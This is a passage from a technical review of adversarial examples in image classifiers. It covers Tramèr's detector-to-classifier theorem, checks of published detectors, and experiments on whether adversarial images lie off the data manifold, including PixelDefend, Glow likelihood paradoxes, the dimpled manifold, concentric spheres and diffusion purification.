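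Most researchers already assume that robust classifiers exist, since human vision seems to be one. The theorem goes further by showing how to build one from an existing detector, with no extra training data. Tramèr argued that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the failures are on new images. For a synthetic task with Gaussian data, robustness provably requires more data, however much computation is available. If the same is true of photographs, a detector that implies a slow, record-breaking classifier is about as surprising as a fast record-breaking classifier.

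Tramèr acknowledged that nobody knew whether extra computation could make classifiers more robust. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that computing more after seeing the input can help, but their proof covers only a generative task they constructed for the purpose.

The theorem shows how valuable a reliable test of improbability would be, though not whether adversarial images are improbable. If a density estimate accepted natural images and rejected every mislabelled image within $\epsilon$ of them, a defender could recover the right label for an image perturbed by up to $\epsilon/2$ by searching for a nearby image that the estimate accepts.

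Proofs that limit classifiers also carry over to detectors. If every accurate classifier must have a certain robust error at distance $\epsilon$, every equally accurate detector must have at least that error at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's text gives $\epsilon/2$ here, but the theorem implies $2\epsilon$.)

### Checking published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Few of the papers reported robust error directly, so he usually had to bound it by adding the classifier's ordinary error rate, the rate at which natural images were wrongly flagged, and the rate at which attacks were missed.

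For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy. At a false positive rate of 20%, it missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks within an L2 distance of 4. Its robust accuracy at that distance would therefore be at least

$$100\% - (5\% + 20\% + 19\%) = 56\%.$$

This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. On MNIST, the same paper allowed a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker who can change an image that much could often replace one digit with another.

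For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table shows six of the 14. The percentages are robust accuracies, and the right-hand column gives them for attacks at half the distance listed in the second column.

| Detector | Data and distance | Detector's implied accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, 0.5 per pixel | at least 98% | 94% |
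| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, 26/255 per value | at least 7% | 5% |

Some of the margins are small. Tramèr also treated results against particular attacks as claims about every attack within a given distance, though not all of the papers made such claims. Feinman and colleagues' 2.7, for instance, matches the average size of one attack's perturbations rather than a limit they set. So the check is stronger evidence that detection rates on fixed attacks overstate robustness than that each group claimed something impossible.

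A detector can pass the check and still fail. Roth and colleagues' detector passed because its result was below the record for classifiers, but an attack designed for that detector had already evaded it every time.

Tramèr found closer agreement among certified defences, which prove that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given image. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier he cited had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. These results fit the factor of two well, but the comparison covers only one pair of methods on one dataset.

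### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers tested with a standard set of four attacks. The newest model on the list dates from 2024. The table shows the most robust classifier in each category and the distance at which a detector would need the same robust accuracy to match it.

| Data and distance | Accuracy on natural images | Robust accuracy | Matching distance for a detector |
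|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | L2 of 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8/255 |

The Mahalanobis detector's results still imply a record-setting classifier, with 81% robust accuracy at a distance of 10/255. The best classifier on the list has 75.3% at the easier distance of 8/255.

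Applying the reverse construction to the first classifier in the table would give a detector that is robust at 16/255 on about 75% of CIFAR-10 images. But the detector would reject about 18% of all natural images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

### A faster, approximate search

A defender can replace the exact search with a few gradient steps. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) did this with adversarially trained classifiers. Its detector attacks each input within a small radius and rejects the input if the predicted label changes.

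The midpoint argument also works with unequal distances. If a classifier is robust at distance $r$ and the detector searches a radius $s$ no larger than $r$, the detector is robust at $r + s$. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and a search radius of 0.1, so the detector should work up to about 0.4. At 0.4, rejecting images that the classifier labeled with low confidence failed for every digit, while the gradient search failed for 9.6% with one of the classifiers.

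The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10. The search radius was limited to 1.4 brightness levels to avoid rejecting more than about 5% of correctly classified natural images. Under adaptive attacks at 8/255, the failure rate fell from 50% to 43%.

Chen and colleagues also objected to treating rejections of altered images as harmless. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. One earlier MNIST detector had 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection against pixel changes of up to 0.4, but an attacker could get 99.3% of test digits rejected by changing pixels by at most 0.02. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the system could easily do so.

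### Cases the theorem does not cover

Robust detection could still take much less computation than robust classification. For many error-correcting codes, checking that a message is valid takes only simple sums, but finding the nearest valid message is NP-hard in general. A fast detector could therefore be useful even if the classifier derived from it were too slow to run.

The definitions of robust error also count mislabelled points even if no attacker could find them. Gluch and colleagues describe earlier work on tasks where no classifier can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. That work used digital signatures to build classifiers that withstand attackers with limited computing power.

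The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. A patch attack can change one small square of the image arbitrarily, and its size is usually measured as the size of that square. If one patch changes the top left corner and another changes the bottom right, a single patch that makes both changes would have to cover nearly the whole image. The size of the combined change can therefore be much larger than the sum of the two patch sizes.

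Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied attackers and defenders with limited computation. They proved that for classification, detecting attacks is equivalent to answering correctly despite them. But under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a generative task in which a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect the attack. A related proof by Gluch and colleagues uses the fact that when two classifiers disagree about a label, at least one of them is wrong. This isn't true of generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers and two different ones may both be right.

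Tramèr's detector also judges each input alone by a fixed rule, so the theorem doesn't directly cover two-sample tests on batches. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adapted the reverse construction for a defender who sees the whole unlabelled test set before training the final model. Its practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier it cited. A classifier attacked at 4/255 is the fairer comparison under Tramèr's conversion, and the best of those already had about 79% robust accuracy.

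A defender can also look at a user's past queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced this approach against attackers who can't see inside the model and have to send it many similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) looks for runs of similar queries and then tests whether the model's outputs drift over time. They drift when an attacker refines an image, but usually not when a camera sends similar frames. Averaged over five attacks, the method caught nearly all attack queries, with false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. An adaptive attack on its similarity check produced no adversarial image within 50,000 queries. An attacker can avoid such a long run of queries by preparing the image on a substitute model.

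## Direct tests of whether adversarial images lie off the data

To find out where adversarial images lie, researchers have estimated the density of natural images, mapped the data manifold, and constructed datasets whose distribution they know exactly. These tests are needed because breaking a detector doesn't settle whether adversarial images are improbable under the data distribution.

### The likelihood of a perturbed image

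Carlini and Wagner's finding that density rose in 80% of their CIFAR-10 attacks concerned density in the classifier's last hidden layer. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, estimated the density of the images themselves. They used a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value from the ones before it, row by row. The product of these predictions is the probability of the whole image:

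$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

They trained the PixelCNN on natural images alone, without any information about the attacks or the classifier.

To turn the likelihood into a test, they counted how many of the $N$ training images were no more likely than the input. If that number is $T$, the p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an input with $T = 499$ has a p-value of 500/50,001, or about 0.01.

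The p-values of natural images should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of CIFAR-10 test images nearly did. Attacks that changed colour values by up to 8 of 256 levels shifted the p-values towards 0. The shift was clearest for the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, and weaker for DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which make smaller changes. Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial images lie mainly in low-probability regions and fool classifiers because the training data contain few examples from those regions.

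One of their controls weakens the second half of that conclusion. Random changes of up to 8 levels also lowered the likelihood, but the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92% to 87%, whereas the basic iterative method reduced it to zero. So low likelihood isn't enough to make the classifier wrong, and a detector based on it would also flag many harmless noisy images.

Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN to repair images. Their defence, PixelDefend, goes through the colour values in order and replaces each with the value within 16 levels of it that is most likely under the PixelCNN. Afterwards, p-values barely distinguished images from the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks from natural ones. An ordinary classifier's accuracy under the strongest of the 8-level attacks rose from 0% to 46%.

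Athalye and colleagues then attacked the repair step and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 9% at about the same limit. The misclassified images had already been repaired, so moving an image towards higher likelihood doesn't guarantee a correct label. However, the result doesn't show that the repaired images were as likely as natural ones.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

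The PixelCNN result is reliable only if the model estimates density accurately. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues checked such estimates in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) by giving generative models images from a different dataset than the one they were trained on. Their main model was Glow, which can compute density exactly because it turns an image into simple random noise by reversible steps. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image.

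After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN house numbers. Over 3,072 colour values, the difference is about 3,300 bits. Fewer bits mean higher density, so the density at a typical house number was about $10^{994}$ times higher than at a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

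In many dimensions, an image can have high density without being typical. For a Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, the density at the centre is about $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical sample, yet nearly every sample lies about 55 units from the centre. The region around the centre is so small that it contains almost no probability. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the house-number result to the position and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

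Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) gave a related explanation for data near low-dimensional manifolds in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. A region there can have very high density but contain very little probability, which is why the models never generate images from it. They proposed combining the likelihood with an estimate of local intrinsic dimension from the same model, a method that also works for diffusion models.

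PixelDefend's test flags only low likelihoods, so with a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 it would accept most images of house numbers. Comparing an adversarial image with its original is more reliable, because the two differ only in the perturbation. The drop in likelihood that Song and colleagues found is therefore probably real. But they also noted that a PixelCNN easily detects perturbations that lower the likelihood but not those that raise it, so an attacker could use the latter to avoid detection.

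### Nearly at right angles to the manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training happens in two phases. The decision boundary first moves very close to the whole image manifold. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

If the image manifold is a flat sheet, the boundary is a second sheet that almost touches it, passing just below the cats and just above the dogs. The nearest dog is far from a cat along the sheet, but a tiny step down from the cat crosses the boundary. In Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary account, the nearest error is also just off the manifold, but the boundary cuts through the manifold at a slant instead of following it everywhere.

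Small networks trained on two- and three-dimensional data developed boundaries of this shape. Nobody can draw the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network, so Shamir and colleagues measured the boundary's average distance from the test images. The distance fell quickly in the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated without falling further, as the account predicts.

To test the direction of real perturbations, they trained autoencoders, then made small changes to each image's latent code to find the directions along the manifold. This gave 16 directions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoders each covered only two classes. They then split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and ran further attacks restricted to either the manifold directions or the perpendicular ones.

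| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation, divided by the length of its part along the manifold | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Share of the attack's effect due to the part along the manifold | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed when moving only along the manifold, relative to a free attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
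| Distance needed when moving only off the manifold, relative to a free attack | 1.03 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |

A ratio of 5.59 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so the perturbations are close to perpendicular to the manifold, but random perturbations are too. With $n$ pixel values and $k$ manifold directions, the expected ratio for a random vector is about $\sqrt{n/k}$, and the attack exceeded this only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the perturbations ran along the manifold considerably more than random ones would. Attacks seem to leave the manifold mainly because nearly all directions lead off it, and much less because networks are especially sensitive to those directions.

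The other rows add less evidence than they seem to. If the classifier is roughly linear near the image and the attack follows its gradient, a ratio of $R$ implies that the part along the manifold produces $1/R^2$ of the effect and that an attack restricted to the manifold has to move $R$ times as far. For the three datasets, $1/R^2$ is about 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the measured shares, and the measured distances are close to $R$.

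The estimate of the manifold is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 autoencoder's reconstructions were on average 7.88 from the originals in L2 distance, while a successful attack needed only about 0.30. The mean squared error they give implies a distance of about 0.55 instead, which is still larger than the attack. The method assumes that the estimated manifold has the right directions even though its position is off. Two examples give this some support. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, the part of the perturbation along the manifold opened the loops, and in one that turned a plane into a ship, it coloured the grass blue.

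### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided having to estimate density by choosing the data distribution themselves. They drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained a network with two hidden layers to classify which sphere each point was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on another 20 million.

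They then attacked the classifier without leaving the data. After every gradient step, they rescaled the point to its original length, which put it back on its own sphere and so preserved its true label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The distribution is uniform on each sphere, so these errors have exactly the same density as correctly labelled points, and no density estimate, however accurate, could detect them. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that there is no hope of finding an identifying characteristic of adversarial examples in this setting. That is slightly too strong, since a defender could measure a point's distance from the origin and check whether the classifier's label matches, but this requires solving the classification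 problem itself.

The errors are so near because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the unit sphere. By a known theorem, the arrangement that keeps the errors furthest from other points on average is a single cap, consisting of every point whose first coordinate $x_1$ exceeds some value $t$. In 500 dimensions, $x_1$ is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by 2.326 standard deviations 1% of the time, so

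$$t \approx \frac{2.326}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.104.$$

A typical point has $x_1$ close to 0, so it is only about 0.10 from the cap. If the errors were arranged any other way, the average distance to the nearest error would be no larger. On a sphere in three dimensions, a 1% cap is a small spot around the pole, 1.27 from a point on the equator. In 500 dimensions, nearly all the area is close to the equator, so a cap has to extend almost to the equator to cover 1%.

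Better accuracy increases the distance very slowly. Doubling it to 0.21 would require the error rate to fall from one in a hundred to less than two in a million. Errors are avoidable, though. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly from 50 million points and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, the same kind of network did have them.

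Photographs and digits are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues showed that the bound does not hold for MNIST. They constructed a set containing 1% of the digits that was on average 6.59 away from a random digit. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate alone does not explain why its errors were so near. The sphere result refutes the claim that adversarial examples must be improbable, but it does not show how often image classifiers have probable ones.

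### Adversarial letters that belong to the dataset

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used data closer to real images. They made the FONTS dataset by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. Because a program generates every image from a few settings, the manifold is known. They also used EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, and approximated its manifold around each image with the 50 nearest neighbours.

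They first ran an ordinary attack and looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each adversarial image. On both FONTS and EMNIST, this was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. A random perturbation would also do this on FONTS. With typeface and letter fixed, the FONTS manifold has only 6 dimensions out of 784, so a random perturbation would have less than 1% of its squared length along them.

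They then attacked the settings instead of the pixels. If $z$ holds the settings for an image and $\text{dec}$ is the program that draws it, the attack looks for a small change $\zeta$ that maximises the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the true label $y$:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3.$$

The result is another image that the dataset could have contained, such as the same letter at a slightly different angle. Such images existed, but they were harder to find than ordinary adversarial images. For EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues replaced the drawing program with a learned generator for each class, and the attack made changes such as removing the tail of an 8.

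Under this definition, an image counts as adversarial only if its true label is still the most probable one. Otherwise, turning a 5 into a 6 could count as fooling the classifier. Using a separate generator for each class is meant to keep the true label from changing, but a learned generator may sometimes produce an ambiguous character.

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, while the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed. They argued that on-manifold adversarial images are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on a test set, but found by deliberate search. Training on these images also made the classifiers more accurate, especially on FONTS. The benefit largely disappeared on pictures of clothing, where the learned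 generators matched the data less well.

They also stated that ordinary adversarial images have zero probability. This is true if the manifold is infinitely thin. But real photographs contain camera noise, which gives the manifold some thickness, and a perturbation smaller than that thickness is not necessarily improbable.

### Why both findings can be true

An ordinary attack looks for a nearby error in any direction and usually stops when it finds one. In Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the nearest error was about 0.30 away when the attack could move freely and 1.87 away when it had to stay on the manifold. The free attack never gets as far as 1.87, so nearly all its results are off the manifold, even though there are errors on it too. The spheres are different because the data fill 499 of the 500 dimensions, so an attack that stays on the data loses only one direction.

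*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that theorists now treat the two kinds of perturbation separately. The distinction also clarifies which meaning of "out-of-distribution" each experiment supports. Stutz and colleagues and Shamir and colleagues provide evidence that images from ordinary attacks are improbable, at least relative to a thin manifold. Song and colleagues showed that the PixelCNN's likelihood differs under particular attacks. Security requires a statistic that works against every attack, and none of these experiments shows that one does. The on-manifold letters show that distance from the manifold can't be that statistic.

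A perfect test of whether an image is on the manifold would still make attacks harder. On Shamir and colleagues' figures, a CIFAR-10 attacker would have to increase the size of the change from 0.30 to 1.87, or typically from 1.4 to almost 9 brightness levels per colour value. That is close to the limit of 8 levels used in many experiments, so the attacker would often stay within the usual limits. However, some changes of that size along the manifold might alter what the picture shows, and those would no longer count as adversarial.

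### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, natural or not. They started from random noise and changed it until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. After collecting many such images, they measured how many directions the collection spread out in, using the participation ratio. With $\lambda_j$ for the variance along principal component $j$, this is

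$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of images spans from how evenly its variance is spread across components. Two components with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. For the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method gave about 20 dimensions for natural images and 500 or more for the network's class. The figures for CLIP were similarly high, even for a prompt of random letters.

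Salvatore and colleagues argued that if the network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture must be close to it. In a simplified model with random ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random image fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose to 3,072. Among the 18 real networks they compared, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional class regions, and images were further from those regions.

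This would explain why there are so many errors just off the manifold. But the search starts from random noise, which already varies in every direction, so if it changes each starting image only a little, the collection will have a high participation ratio whatever the region looks like near natural images. The low ratio for natural images also limits the sphere argument, because on a unit sphere in 20 dimensions, the formula for a 1% error region gives 0.52 instead of 0.10.

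Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the vectors that CLIP computes from images. The vectors of adversarial images had more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. The researchers took this as evidence that attacks leave the manifold, but they measured vectors inside the model, not the images themselves.

### Evidence from diffusion models

A diffusion model can purify an image by adding noise and then removing it. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that this moved adversarial images further from their originals, contrary to the common explanation that it returns them to their originals. On CIFAR-10, with adversarial changes of up to 8/255, the average L2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification.

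Yet purified images as a group were more like clean ones, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by their features in a neural network. Images can therefore move closer to the manifold while moving away from their originals. How far this distance fell did not reliably predict robustness.

Most of the movement came from the purifier's random noise. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise, perturbed versions of an image ended up much closer together, and their typical distance from the centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Their analysis suggests that the purifier compresses perturbations that point off the manifold and largely preserves those along it. This fits the evidence that ordinary attacks mostly move images off the manifold.

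Accuracy was 59% against an attack that averaged over the random noise, but only 24% when the attacker knew the exact noise in advance. Real attackers wouldn't know the noise, but the experiment shows that the classifier still mislabels many images after purification. If purified images are close to the manifold, then many of the images it mislabels are also close to the manifold.

Diffusion models also make it possible to repeat Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold attack with detailed photographs. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the random noise from which a diffusion model generates an image until an ImageNet classifier gives the wrong label. The resulting pictures showed only minor visible changes. The generator can produce each of these pictures, but they may still be improbable, because the search may settle on starting noise that would almost never occur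 by chance.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) applies the same idea to classifiers that distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. Training on images made by altering the starting noise improved generalisation considerably more than training on pixel-level attacks. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that on-manifold adversarial images are ordinary errors, because training on them also helped with unattacked images.
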